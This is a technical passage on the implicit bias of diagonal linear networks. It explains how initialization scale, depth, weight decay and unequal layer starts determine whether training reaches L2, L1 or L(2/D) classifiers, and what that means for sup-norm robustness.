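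Pesme and colleagues ran mirror descent on 80 two-dimensional points with three different potentials, changing only the geometry of the updates. All three runs drove the loss towards zero, but they led to different classifiers. The squared L2 norm led to the L2 solution, the hyperbolic entropy to the L1 solution, and a potential built from the hyperbolic cosine to the classifier whose largest weight was as small as possible.

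The two-point example from regression shows what the theorem means for robustness. The points are (1, 0) and (2, 1), both labelled +1. Regression required an exact fit, which gave the weights (1, −1) and a sup-norm margin of 1/2. The exponential loss does not penalize scores above 1. The weights start in the direction (3, 1), where the margin is 0.75, and converge to the direction (1, 0), where the margin is 1, the largest possible.

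The theorem requires that the gradient of the potential grow without bound as the weights diverge. At depth 2, the gradient's entries are arcsinh(w_i/2α²), which grow without bound, though only logarithmically. At depths above 2, the gradient stays bounded, so the training points' contributions have a finite total and early contributions never become a negligible share of it. Pesme and colleagues note in their closing section that the potentials for these depths all have the L1 norm as their horizon function. But the deeper networks are known to approach stationary points of the L(2/D) problem, which can differ from the L1 solution. The theorem's conclusion can therefore fail when the gradient is bounded.

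### The boundary at α²

Pesme and colleagues left open how fast the direction converges, which matters more for robustness in practice than the limit does. Moroshko and colleagues had already approached this question in 2020 by letting α grow, stopping each run at a loss ε that depends on α, and asking which classifier results when log(1/ε) grows more slowly than α², in proportion to it, or faster.

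The speed factor 4√(w_i² + 4α⁴) suggests the answer. At loss ε the weights have a size of order log(1/ε). As long as this is far below α², all weights move at nearly the same speed, as in a linear model. Moroshko and colleagues proved that the classifier then converges to the L2 solution. If log(1/ε) grows in proportion to α², so that the ratio

μ = α² / log(1/ε)

tends to a positive constant, the classifier converges to the minimizer of Q_μ subject to y⟨w,x⟩ ≥ 1. Here Q_μ is the regression penalty Q with μ in place of α². If log(1/ε) grows faster than α², the limit is the L1 solution.

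According to these results, when α is large, the classifier first approaches the L2 solution, then follows the path of Q_μ minimizers as μ falls, and finally reaches the L1 solution. If α is ten times larger, the classifier goes through the same stages, but log(1/loss) must be a hundred times larger to reach each one. For example, a point on the path reached at a loss of 10^-5 with the smaller α is reached at 10^-500 with the larger one.

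Convergence to the L1 norm is slowest at the end, because Q_μ approaches it only logarithmically. To bring the penalty within a relative error δ of the L1 norm for all vectors at once, log(1/ε) must be of order α² exp(1/δ). On a given dataset, the minimizer may get close to the L1 solution much sooner, as it does in regression.

Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, added an estimate of the training time needed to approach the L1 norm, as part of a theory that also covers nonlinear networks. During training, the quantity Σ√(w_i² + 4α⁴) takes the place of the norm. It exceeds ‖w‖₁ by up to 2α²d, where d is the dimension, so it cannot resemble the L1 norm until ‖w‖₁ is at least comparable to 2α²d. The weights grow only like log t, so this takes time of about exp(2α²d), which is exponential in d if α is fixed. To avoid this, they recommend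 a setting equivalent to 2α² = 1/d, or α ≈ 0.22 in ten dimensions and 0.07 in a hundred.

Their estimate is the time when the two quantities become comparable, but the classifier may still be far from the L1 solution at that point. In the running example with α = 1, exp(2α²d) is about 5·10^8, and by then the sup-norm margin has risen only from 1.5 to 1.65.

### When the support vectors change

Moroshko and colleagues' result for the L2 solution needs no further condition on the data, but their other two results require the support vectors to be stable. This means that any training point that is not a support vector of the limiting classifier must keep its y⟨w,x⟩ above the smallest such value in the training set by a fixed factor, from a stage when log(1/ε) is still negligible compared with α² until training ends.

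The assumption is needed because the optimality condition for the Q_μ minimizer allows contributions only from support vectors, while under mirror flow the transformed weights arcsinh(w_i/2α²) accumulate contributions from all points since the start of training. If a point was a support vector for a substantial part of the run and then stopped being one, its past contribution remains in the sum, and the weights do not satisfy the condition. When training continues forever at a fixed α, later contributions dilute the old one, so the theorem of Pesme and colleagues does not need this assumption.

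The boundary at α² does not depend on the support vectors being stable. Moroshko and colleagues show that the linearized model has stable support vectors on almost every dataset, so a network whose support vectors are unstable has already left the kernel regime.

Experiments testing the theory used datasets of three points in three dimensions, so that the direction of w could be plotted on a sphere. To reach very small losses, each gradient was divided by the current loss, which keeps the steps from shrinking. In the simplest dataset, the L2 and L1 solutions have the same support vectors. At α = 100 and α = 10,000, the trajectories were indistinguishable, going from the average of the data to the L2 solution and then along the predicted path to the L1 solution. With smaller α, the trajectories skipped the L2 solution and headed more directly for the L1 solution.

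The losses along the way are extremely small. At α = 100, the classifier has moved just visibly away from the L2 solution at μ = 0.5, where the loss is about 10^-8700. It comes close to the L1 solution at μ = 0.001, where the loss is below 10^-4,000,000. Even at α = 1, getting that close requires a loss of about 10^-434. Moroshko and colleagues also measured the training accuracy at which the L1 norm comes within 5% of its minimum. This accuracy grew in proportion to α², as the theory predicts, even at small α, where the theorems do not apply.

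In another dataset, the L1 solution is not unique. Every run converged to an L1 solution, but α determined which one. All L1 solutions have the same sup-norm margin on the training points, so the choice affects the classifier only on other inputs.

The stability condition failed on a dataset whose L2 and L1 solutions have different support vectors. For this dataset, the path of Q_μ minimizers has a kink at μ ≈ 0.04. Trajectories followed the path up to the kink and then left it, but still ended at the L1 solution. With larger α, they stayed on the path somewhat longer. It is still unknown whether they would follow it all the way for a large enough α, and Moroshko and colleagues could not run the simulations that might settle this.

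### One training point at different losses

With a single training point, the support vector cannot change, and the classifier is on the path exactly, at every α. In the running example the weights are again w_i = 2α² sinh(s·x_i), as in regression. The number s now keeps growing during training, and the loss exp(−⟨w,x⟩) determines it through

log(1/ε) = 2α² Σ x_i sinh(s·x_i).

The direction of w depends only on s, which depends only on the ratio log(1/ε)/α². A loss of 10^-2 at α = 0.1 therefore gives the same classifier, up to scale, as a loss of 10^-200 at α = 1. The table lists the sup-norm margin at several losses. The L2 solution has margin 1.5 and the L1 solution has margin 3. The last column is for the hundred-dimensional example, where these margins are 1.83 and 10.

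| α | Loss 10^-2 | Loss 10^-8 | Loss 10^-16 | Loss 10^-100 | d = 100, loss 10^-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.73 | 2.32 | 1.85 |
| 0.1 | 2.51 | 2.78 | 2.85 | 2.95 | 6.57 |
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 9.89 |

By the limit theorem, every row converges to 3, or to 10 in the last column, but at practical training losses the rows differ widely. At α = 1, reducing the loss from 10^-2 to 10^-100 raises the margin by 0.81, while reducing α to 0.1 and stopping at a loss of 10^-2 raises it by 1.00.

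At α = 1, reaching a margin of 1.97 requires a loss near 10^-35, and reaching 2.72 requires a loss near 10^-554. Standard double precision cannot represent a loss of 10^-554, because its smallest positive value is about 5·10^-324. At α = 0.1, reaching a margin of 2.72 requires a loss of about 3·10^-6.

The difference in training time is even larger. In this example s grows at the rate 4ε, so its growth slows in proportion to the loss. Gradient flow reaches the margin of 2.72 at α = 0.1 after about 2,600 units of time. At α = 1, it needs about 10^32 units to reach 1.97. Dividing the gradient by the loss, as Moroshko and colleagues did, removes most of this time but does not change the number of digits.

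Close to the L1 solution, the remaining gap in the margin shrinks roughly as (log(1/ε))^(−2/3), where ε is the loss. Halving the gap therefore requires log(1/ε) to grow almost threefold, for example by reducing the loss from 10^-8 to about 10^-23. Reducing α by a factor of only about 1.7 gives the same improvement.

For a diagonal network trained to a realistic loss, the initialization scale α determines how robust the classifier is. The L1 limit holds for every α, but when α is 1 or above, it is almost useless for predicting the classifier that training actually produces.

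A limit direction can be just as uninformative for a plain linear classifier. Xiao and Jia (2026), in *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization*, studied logistic regression that starts from a large weight vector w, such as one left over from an earlier task. Their initialization scale R is the size of the initial w, whereas in the diagonal network w starts at zero however large α is. They proved that for large R the path of w/R consists of straight segments, along which w first corrects the misclassified points and then increases the smallest y⟨w,x⟩. In one of their examples, the loss on a separate evaluation point is close to zero at the start and end of training but rises to about R/25 in between, which can't be inferred from the limit direction of w.

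### What a very small α costs

A smaller α makes the classifier more robust at every loss in the table, but it may also lengthen the initial wait near the saddle point at w = 0. In the regression setting of Pesme and Flammarion, this wait lasts for a time of order log(1/α).

A general bound greatly overestimates the delay in classification. Moroshko and colleagues proved that at depth 2 the loss after time t is at most 1/(1 + 8α²γ²t), where γ is the largest Euclidean margin the data allow. For the running example with α = 0.01, this guarantees a loss of 1/2 only after about 70 units of time, while the actual time is 0.7. The bound uses the weights' initial speed, but at depth 2 the weights soon begin to grow exponentially.

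In classification, too, the delay grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. In the running example, gradient flow brings the loss down to 10^-2 in 0.7 units of time at α = 1, 2.9 at α = 0.1, 3.1 at α = 0.01 and only 6.2 at α = 10^-10. Reducing α from 1 to 0.01 nearly doubles the margin and increases the training time by less than a factor of five.

Greater depth and smaller steps can make the delay much longer. In deeper linear networks, the escape from zero follows a power law instead of an exponential, according to *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021). A smaller learning rate also means more steps for the same amount of training time. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, argue that this is an obstacle in fine-tuning, where learning rates are usually small. In their experiments, stochastic gradient descent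 with a small learning rate failed to leave the saddle points, while Adam left them. Adam behaves much like sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient doesn't mean a tiny step.

A very small α has another drawback, which cannot appear in the one-point example. Take two training points, (4, 1) and (1, 3), both labelled +1. The L2 and L1 solutions are both w = (2/11, 3/11), with a sup-norm margin of 2.2. A network with a large α starts in the direction (5, 4), where the margin is already 1.89, and then improves.

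With a tiny α, the first feature takes over. While both weights are negligible, the two points contribute equally, and w₁ and w₂ grow exponentially at rates in the ratio 5 : 4. By the time w₁ has grown from about α² to about 1, w₂ has reached only about α^0.4. From then on w₁ alone classifies both points correctly, and the gradient fades before w₂ can catch up. Solving the equations for small α gives

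w₂ ≈ 4.8 · α^0.4 · w₁³

for as long as w₂ remains small compared with w₁. At α = 10^-10 and a loss of 10^-2, w₂ is less than 1% of w₁ and the sup-norm margin is 1.01. At a loss of 10^-8 the margin is still only 1.17. With α = 0.01, it is close to 2.2 at that loss.

This is consistent with the theorems, because training forever leads to a margin of 2.2 at any α, and Moroshko and colleagues' results concern large α. But it shows that the ratio μ is an unreliable guide when α is tiny. At α = 10^-10 and a loss of 10^-8, μ is below 10^-21, so one would expect a classifier very close to the L1 solution. In regression, the network would have to use the second feature, because the squared loss cannot reach zero without it. In classification, a single feature that separates the data is enough to make the loss small, which also shrinks the gradient that would make the other features' weights grow.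 At a given final loss, the most robust network may therefore have a small α but not the smallest.

### Weight decay as a way around extreme losses

With weight decay, a network with a large α can leave the kernel regime at ordinary losses, through the same kind of abrupt switch as in regression. If the penalty is (λ/2)(‖u₊‖² + ‖u₋‖²), every parameter shrinks at the relative rate λ in addition to its usual motion. The product u₊u₋, which would otherwise stay at α², becomes α²e^(−2λt). At time t, the network therefore behaves roughly as if it had been initialized at scale αe^(−λt), which falls to 1 at t = (log α)/λ.

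Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that the change of regime is sharp as α grows and λ shrinks like a power of 1/α. For any constant c between 0 and 1, the classifier at time (1 − c)(log α)/λ has the direction of the L2 solution. At some time between (log α)/λ and (1 + c)(log α)/λ, its parameters come close to satisfying the stationarity conditions of the problem that the L1 solution solves. As with Lyu and Li's theorem, stationarity alone does not guarantee the L1 solution, though Lyu and colleagues expect that such a guarantee could be proved for diagonal networks.

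In their experiment, the inputs had 100,000 coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the label depended on only three of them. They trained on 256 points with λ = 0.001, starting from parameters with a total Euclidean norm of 128. The network soon fitted the training set but did no better than guessing on new inputs. Much later, its test accuracy rose abruptly to 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking.

The norm of 128 corresponds to α ≈ 0.29, which is not small relative to the size of each weight, since 100,000 weights jointly determine the output. Without weight decay, Jacobs and Montúfar's time estimate, exp(2α²d), would be exp(16,384), or about 10^7100 units of time. When Lyu and colleagues removed weight decay in an experiment with a nonlinear network, the test accuracy still rose eventually, but gradually and after an exponentially longer time.

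They also built a dataset with the opposite outcome. Its labels came from a classifier with a large Euclidean margin but no large sup-norm margin, and its training set had 32 points. The network reached 100% test accuracy early in training, while it was near the L2 solution, but fell to nearly 50%, the level of guessing, after the switch. Lyu and colleagues measured accuracy only on unperturbed inputs, but a large sup-norm margin on the training points cannot make up for chance-level accuracy on new ones.

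## What extra depth changes

Most of the results so far concern depth 2. Deeper networks get close to the L1 solution without needing nearly as small a loss, if α is at most 1. However, training them indefinitely need not lead to the L1 solution, and the resulting classifier can be less robust than the one a plain linear model learns.

### Weight dynamics at depth D

Let g_i again be the negative gradient of the loss for weight i. By the chain rule, each coordinate of a depth-D network obeys

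du₊/dt = D u₊^(D−1) g, du₋/dt = −D u₋^(D−1) g.

At depth 2 the product u₊u₋ never changes. For D above 2, a different combination is constant. The quantity 1/u₊^(D−2) falls at the rate D(D−2)g while 1/u₋^(D−2) rises at the same rate, so their sum stays at its initial value. If G_i is the sum of g_i over time, then

1/u₊^(D−2) = 1/α^(D−2) − D(D−2)G_i,

and the equation for u₋ has a plus sign. Solving for the parameters gives the formula that Moroshko and colleagues use for the effective weights:

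w_i = α^D h_D(z_i), with z_i = D(D−2)α^(D−2) G_i

and h_D(z) = (1 − z)^(−D/(D−2)) − (1 + z)^(−D/(D−2)).

Both parameters stay positive, so z_i always lies between −1 and 1, and the weight goes to infinity as z_i approaches either end. At depth 2, a weight can become infinite only if G_i does, but at depth 3 and beyond a finite G_i is enough, and nearly everything that follows comes from this difference.

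At greater depth, a weight's speed also depends more strongly on its size. Once a weight is well above α^D, it moves at about D²|w_i|^(2−2/D) times its negative gradient. Under the same gradient, a weight of 0.1 moves 10 times as fast as a weight of 0.01 at depth 2, 22 times as fast at depth 3 and 63 times as fast at depth 10.

### The penalty and its bounded price

The argument that produced the penalty Q at depth 2 works here too. Under the squared loss, an exact fit reached by gradient flow minimizes the penalty whose derivative with respect to w_i is z_i. Woodworth and colleagues found this penalty in 2020. It is

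Q^D(w) = Σ q^D(w_i/α^D),

where q^D is the integral of the inverse function of h_D, starting from zero.

For weights far below α^D, the derivative is proportional to the weight, so Q^D behaves like the squared L2 norm, as before. For large positive weights, the derivative approaches 1, whereas at depth 2 it keeps rising logarithmically. Suppose α^D = 0.0001. At depth 2, the derivative is 16% higher at a weight of 0.3 than at a weight of 0.1. At depth 3, it is only about 3% higher (0.93 compared with 0.90). If the derivative has nearly the same size at all nonzero weights, minimizing Q^D is nearly the same as minimizing the L1 norm.

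Expanding h_D for large weights shows what remains of the difference:

α^D Q^D(w) ≈ ‖w‖₁ − (D/2) α^(D−2) Σ|w_i|^(2/D).

With extra depth, the correction shrinks as a power of α instead of logarithmically. It contains the sum that defines the L(2/D) quasi-norm, with a minus sign. Among exact fits with the same L1 norm, a small α therefore selects the one with the largest such sum, which is the least sparse by that measure.

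### The loss needed to approach the L1 solution

For classification with the exponential loss, Moroshko and colleagues proved their three results for every depth, with α^D replacing α² and Q^D replacing Q. The ratio that determines the penalty between the L2 and L1 limits is then μ = α^D/log(1/ε). The results for this intermediate penalty and for the L1 limit again require stable support vectors, a condition that fails more often beyond depth 2.

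At depths D > 2, bringing the penalty within a relative error δ of the L1 norm requires log(1/ε) of order α^D times a power of 1/δ, compared with α² exp(1/δ) at depth 2. The expansion above gives the power as D/(D−2), which is 3 at depth 3 and 1.25 at depth 10. For δ = 0.1, ignoring constants, the factor multiplying α^D is about 22,000 at depth 2, 1,000 at depth 3 and 18 at depth 10.

The running example, x = (3, 1, …, 1) in ten dimensions, shows how depth affects robustness. It has a single training point, so z_i is proportional to x_i and one number again determines the whole classifier. The table gives the sup-norm margin for α = 1, where α^D is 1 at every depth. The L2 solution has margin 1.5 and the L1 solution has margin 3.

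| Depth | Loss 10^-2 | Loss 10^-8 | Loss 10^-16 | Loss 10^-100 | Loss 10^-554 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.73 | 2.32 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 1.69 | 1.92 | 2.61 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.85 | 2.17 | 2.80 | 2.96 |

In the last column, log(1/ε) is 1276. Depth 3 reaches the depth-2 margin of 2.72 at a loss near 10^-150, and depth 10 reaches it near 10^-70. These losses are still extremely small, but standard double precision can represent them. At a loss of 10^-8, which real training can reach, increasing the depth from 2 to 10 raises the margin by only 0.25.

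The margin improves faster at depth 3 because the nine small weights stop growing. At depth 2 they keep growing throughout training, though more slowly than the first weight. At depth 3, z₁ cannot exceed 1 and the other z_i are a third as large, so each small weight levels off at α³h₃(1/3), or about 3α³. Only the first weight continues to grow, and the gap to the best margin shrinks in proportion to 1/log(1/ε). Halving the gap therefore requires doubling log(1/ε), compared with almost tripling it at depth 2.

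The effect of depth can reverse at a different α, because α^D falls with depth if α is below 1 and rises if α is above 1. At α = 0.5 and a loss of 10^-8, the margins at depths 2, 3 and 10 are 1.94, 2.47 and 3.00. At α = 2, the margins are 1.86, 1.83 and 1.50, even at a loss of 10^-100. A ten-layer network with α = 2 has α^D = 1024 and stays very close to the L2 solution.

Moroshko and colleagues simulated the same three depths on one of their three-point datasets. The L1, L(2/3) and L(2/10) problems have the same solution on this dataset, so depth could affect only how fast the networks approached it. They fixed α^D at 0.1 or 1 and tracked how far the L1 norm was above its minimum. The norm approached its minimum at larger losses in deeper networks and in networks with a smaller α^D. At each depth, log(1/ε) was proportional to α^D, with a smaller constant for deeper networks.

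Against this gain stands a longer wait near w = 0. In the running example, the first weight takes off when z₁ approaches 1, which happens after about

1/(3D(D−2)α^(D−2))

units of time. At depth 2 the wait grows only like log(1/α). With α = 0.01, gradient flow needs about 12 units of time to reach a loss of 10^-2 at depth 3, compared with 3.1 at depth 2. With α = 10^-10 it needs about a billion, compared with 6.2. A ten-layer network with α = 0.1 would wait about 400,000 units. Moroshko and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Ohad Shamir that leaving the initialization can take time exponential in the depth. Very small values of α are therefore practical only in shallow networks, though a deep network needs a less extreme α to make α^D small.

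### Tight rates in regression

Until 2025, comparisons between depths for regression were imprecise because earlier work had only upper bounds on the distance to the smallest-L1 fit, and those were loose or had unspecified constants. Matt and Stöger then proved matching upper and lower bounds, assuming that the smallest-L1 fit is unique. With initialization measured by α^D, the L1 distance between the network's exact fit and the smallest-L1 fit shrinks like (α²)^(1−ϱ) at depth 2 and in proportion to α^D at depth 3 and above. Matt and Stöger also constructed data that attain the bounds in the limit of small α.

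The constant ϱ depends on the data and lies between 0 and 1. When the weights of the smallest-L1 fit change but every training output stays the same, each unit of absolute weight added to features the fit did not use can lower the L1 norm of the weights on the features it did use by at most ϱ. If ϱ were 1 or more, another fit would have an equal or smaller L1 norm. When ϱ is near 1, other fits have an L1 norm almost as small.

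In the running example, ϱ is 1/3 because a unit of weight on the small coordinates replaces a third of a unit on the large one. The rate is therefore α^(4/3) at depth 2, as found earlier, and α³ at depth 3.

For deeper networks, the bounds also contain the factor h_D(ϱ). Increasing the depth from 3 to 10 reduces this factor modestly for ϱ = 1/3, from 2.95 to 0.96, but reduces it from about 1,000 to 17 for ϱ = 0.9. Layers beyond the third therefore help most on data for which other fits have an L1 norm close to the minimum.

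Matt and Stöger tested the effect of noise using random inputs with 60 data points and 300 features, and targets generated from five nonzero weights. Without noise, networks of depths 3, 6 and 9 showed the predicted linear rate. Adding noise to the targets gave the smallest-L1 fit many more nonzero weights and pushed ϱ close to 1. Convergence at depth 2 then became very slow, and deeper networks entered the linear regime at larger values of α^D.

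A further experiment measured the distance to the true weights instead. With 3% noise, networks of depth 3 or more matched the accuracy of the smallest-L1 fit at practical initialization scales, but the depth-2 network did not, even at α² = 10^-7 (α ≈ 0.0003). The experiment did not include perturbed inputs, but among exact fits, a smaller L1 norm also means less sensitivity to sup-norm perturbations of the training points.

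### Endless training and the L(2/D) quasi-norm

In classification, one can also hold α fixed and train indefinitely. Lyu and Li's theorem covers every depth, so the parameters again approach a stationary point of the constrained sum-of-squares problem. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) had already expressed this problem in terms of the effective weights. If D factors multiply to w_i, the sum of their squares is smallest when each has size |w_i|^(1/D), where it equals D|w_i|^(2/D). Minimizing the sum of squares over all parameters therefore minimizes Σ|w_i|^(2/D), and hence the L(2/D) quasi-norm of w. This is the L1 norm at depth 2, but at greater depths it is nonconvex and favours sparse weights more strongly.

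Gunasekar and colleagues studied convolutional networks without nonlinearities, which become diagonal networks after a Fourier transform. They proved that the limit direction is a stationary point of the corresponding L(2/D) problem, assuming that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) proves that the loss of a diagonal network goes to zero if, in every coordinate, the last layer starts smaller than all the others. With one further assumption about directional convergence, it also proves that the weights approach a stationary point of the L(2/D) problem. The condition on the last layer excludes networks whose layers all start equal. For those, a bound by Moroshko and colleagues shows that the loss goes to zero at every depth.

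All these theorems promise a stationary point, and beyond depth 2 this is a weak promise. A classifier is stationary if no small change improves it to first order. For the L(2/D) problem, this means that some non-negative numbers ν_n, which are zero except for support vectors, satisfy

Σ ν_n y_n x_{n,i} = sign(w_i)|w_i|^(2/D−1)

for every nonzero weight, where x_{n,i} is coordinate i of training point n. For zero weights there is no condition at all. The reason is that |w_i|^(2/D) rises infinitely steeply from zero when D is above 2, so the first bit of weight on an unused feature always costs more than it saves, however useful the feature would be in larger amounts. The L1 problem does have a condition on zero weights, which rules out ignoring a feature that would lower the norm. Because that problem is convex, each of its stationary points is a global solution.

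Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, showed that training can converge to a stationary point that is not even a local minimum. Their example is a network of depth 3 or more with a single training point, (1, 1), and all parameters initialized to 1. The two weights stay equal by symmetry, but shifting a little weight from either coordinate to the other would lower the sum of squared parameters. They also proved that each layer of a linear network is optimal given the other layers, so any improvement requires changing at least two layers at once.

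Vardi and colleagues proved that at depth 2 the limit is the L1 solution if no hidden unit's weights vanish relative to the rest. That condition fails whenever the limiting classifier is sparse, as it usually is here. Pesme, Dragomir and Flammarion's 2024 mirror-flow theorem covers sparse limits, but only at depth 2.

In the (1, 1) example, missing the optimum doesn't reduce robustness, because equal weights and a single nonzero weight both have a sup-norm margin of 1. In general, solving the L(2/D) problem is a different objective from maximizing the sup-norm margin, and failing to solve the L(2/D) problem can even improve robustness.

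### Two training points and three features

In this example, x₁ = (1, 0, 0.45) and x₂ = (0, 1, 0.45) are both labelled +1. Each point has a strong feature of its own, and the two share a weaker one. The table compares three classifiers, each scaled to give both points a score of 1.

| Classifier | Direction | L1 norm | Σ\|w_i\|^(2/3) | Sup-norm margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 solution | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
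| L2 solution | (1, 1, 0.9) | 2.064 | 2.34 | 0.4845 |
| L(2/3) solution | (0, 0, 1) | 2.222 | 1.70 | 0.45 |

The third classifier has the lowest L(2/3) quasi-norm because it uses one feature instead of two, although it needs more total weight. A depth-3 network that fully solved its minimization problem would be less robust than a plain linear classifier, which converges to the L2 solution.

From equal initialization, the depth-3 network doesn't solve it. The two points are symmetric, so they contribute equally throughout training, and G₁ = G₂. The shared feature receives 0.45 from each point, so G₃ = 0.9G₁. Because all three weights start at the same scale, z₃ = 0.9z₁. As z₁ and z₂ approach 1, the first two weights go to infinity while the third levels off at about 1,000α³. The margin rises from 0.4845 to 0.50 as the direction converges to (1, 1, 0).

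The margin also approaches its limit sooner at depth 3 than at depth 2. With α = 1 and log(1/ε) = 1276, it is 0.497 at depth 3 and 0.490 at depth 2.

Suppose the third coordinate's parameters start at cα instead of α. Its weight diverges when 3G₃ reaches 1/(cα), and the other two diverge when 3G₁ reaches 1/α. Because G₃ = 0.9G₁, the third weight diverges first if c exceeds 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. The loss then goes to zero through the shared feature alone, G₁ never reaches its threshold, and the network ends at (0, 0, 1). A difference of just over 11% in starting values therefore lowers the final margin from 0.50 to 0.45. With c = 1.2, the margin starts near 0.476 and falls during training, so training longer makes this classifier less robust.

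Zhao and colleagues describe this kind of competition as a race in which a feature's speed is its correlation with the targets and its distance depends on its starting parameters. The shared feature is 10% slower, but larger starting parameters shorten its distance.

In deeper networks, the shared feature needs a smaller advantage in starting value to dominate. At depth D, it dominates if c^(D−2) exceeds 1/0.9, which at depth 10 requires a start only 1.3% larger. At depth 2, it cannot dominate, because the ratio w₃/w₁ is c² sinh(3.6G₁)/sinh(4G₁), which goes to zero as G₁ grows, for any c. The starting values affect only how long this takes.

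The cost in robustness is small here, but it grows with the number of points. Let v be the L(2/D) solution and s a sparse L1 solution with at most n nonzero weights, where n is the number of training points. Then

‖v‖₁ ≤ ‖v‖_{2/D} ≤ ‖s‖_{2/D} ≤ n^(D/2−1) ‖s‖₁,

so the sup-norm margin of v may be smaller than the best one by a factor of up to √n at depth 3 and n⁴ at depth 10. Data of the same form come close to this bound. Take 100 points, each with its own feature of size 1 and a shared feature of size 0.002. The L(2/3) solution uses only the shared feature and has a margin of 0.002. The L1 solution has a margin of 0.01, and the L2 solution has almost the same. For the shared feature to win at depth 3, it would have to start five times as large as the others, but at depth 10 a start 22% larger is enough.

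### Regression and classification compared

If all parameters start equal, regression with a vanishing α leads to the smallest-L1 fit at every depth. The weights stay finite while α^D goes to zero, so the marginal penalty on every nonzero weight approaches 1, which is the optimality condition for the L1 norm. This is consistent with the L(2/D) results for classification, which hold in a different limit, with α fixed and the weights growing without bound.

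The marginal penalties on the growing weights approach 1 there too. Beyond depth 2, however, they still include contributions from points that have stopped being support vectors, so the limit need not be the L1 solution.

Unequal starting values also change the regression limit. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues proved that a deep diagonal network with generic vanishing initialization minimizes a weighted L1 norm, in which the starting values of a feature's parameters determine that feature's penalty. In the two-point example with both targets equal to 1, if the third coordinate of a depth-3 network starts at cα, the norm multiplies the size of the third weight by 1/c. The exact fit (0, 0, 2.22) then has a weighted norm of 2.22/c, compared with 2 for (1, 1, 0), so the limit switches between the two fits at the same c = 1.11.

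### When a small α traps a deeper network

Classification at depth 3 can also go wrong from equal initialization. The earlier example with the points (4, 1) and (1, 3), both labelled +1, shows this. Its L1 and L2 solutions are both (2/11, 3/11), with a sup-norm margin of 2.2. At depth 2, a tiny α delays the second feature, but the feature eventually catches up.

At depth 3, the second feature may never catch up. As at depth 2, the first feature starts ahead, with z₁ and z₂ growing in the ratio 5 : 4. When z₁ gets close to 1, z₂ is about 0.8, and the first weight reaches ordinary size and classifies both points correctly. After that, almost all of the gradient comes from the second point, (1, 3), which raises z₂ three times as fast as z₁. But z₁ can rise only by another amount of order α before its weight is infinite, so z₂ stays below 1.

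With α = 0.01, the second weight never exceeds about 0.0002, however long training continues. The network ends at (1, 0), where the margin is 1. A depth-2 network with the same α has a margin close to 2.2 at a loss of 10^-8, so the extra layer reduces the margin by more than half in this example.

The classifier (1, 0) is a local minimum of the L(2/3) problem, but the global minimum is again (2/11, 3/11). Solving the equations approximately for small α shows that the network converges to (1, 0) when α is below roughly 0.06. With α = 1, it learns both features and reaches a margin of 2.2. When the L1 solution is unique, α affects only how soon a depth-2 network reaches it, but at depth 3 α can also determine which classifier the network reaches. This local minimum does not exist in regression when both targets are 1, because (2/11, 3/11) is then the only exact fit.

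Moroshko and colleagues observed the same dependence on α in simulations at depth 3. On two three-dimensional datasets, networks with a large α first went to the L2 solution. They then stayed near the path of penalty minimizers, which ends at the L1 solution, but turned towards the L(2/3) solution before reaching that end. On one of the datasets, networks with a small α ended at a different local minimum.

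Their explanation is that the support vectors can change during training. If they did not change, the network would have to end at the L1 solution, which would then also have to be a stationary point of the L(2/3) problem. On many datasets it is not a stationary point, so the support vectors must change.

They also trained depth-3 networks on two ten-dimensional datasets. The first had ten random points with coordinates between 0 and 1. Its L(2/3) problem had many local minima, and different values of α led to different ones. A large α led to one quite close to the L1 solution. The second dataset had four points, with one coordinate always equal to 1 and nine noise coordinates between 0 and 0.5. Its L1 and L(2/3) solutions coincide, and networks with a large α reached that shared solution.

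Moroshko and colleagues suggest that gradient flow tends to find the global L(2/3) solution when the data have such a sparse structure. On such data, extra depth brings the network to the most robust classifier sooner. On other data, a deeper network may need a larger α to avoid poor local minima, but it must then be trained to a much smaller loss before it moves away from the L2 solution.

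## Unequal initialization, step size and gradient noise

So far every parameter has started at the same α (apart from the two-point example), and training has followed gradient flow. Real training runs usually differ in both respects. Some of these differences have the same effect as a larger or smaller α. Others give each coordinate its own α, so the network minimizes a weighted L1 norm, which protects best against a different set of perturbations.

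Unless noted otherwise, the theorems in this section concern regression with the squared loss. The experiments measured test error or the recovery of sparse weights, not robustness, so the section's claims about robustness are inferences from the L1 norm.

### Layers that start at different scales

The two layers of a depth-2 network need not hold the same numbers. Azulay and colleagues studied the weights w = u₊v₊ − u₋v₋, multiplied entry by entry, where both u vectors start at u₀ and both v vectors at v₀. Under gradient flow, u₊ changes at the rate v₊g and v₊ at the rate u₊g. The sum u₊ + v₊ therefore grows exponentially with the accumulated gradient G, and the difference u₊ − v₊ shrinks exponentially. For u₋ and v₋ the signs are reversed, and together they give

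w_i = (u₀² + v₀²) sinh(2G_i).

In the network with equal layers, the factor in front of the sinh was 2α². The two-layer network therefore behaves as if α² were the average of u₀² and v₀², so the layer with the larger initialization determines the regime. In the running example with target 1, the sup-norm margin was 2.92 when both layers started at 0.01. If one layer starts at 1 and the other at 0.0001, their product is the same, but the margin drops to 1.50, which is the margin of the L2 solution.

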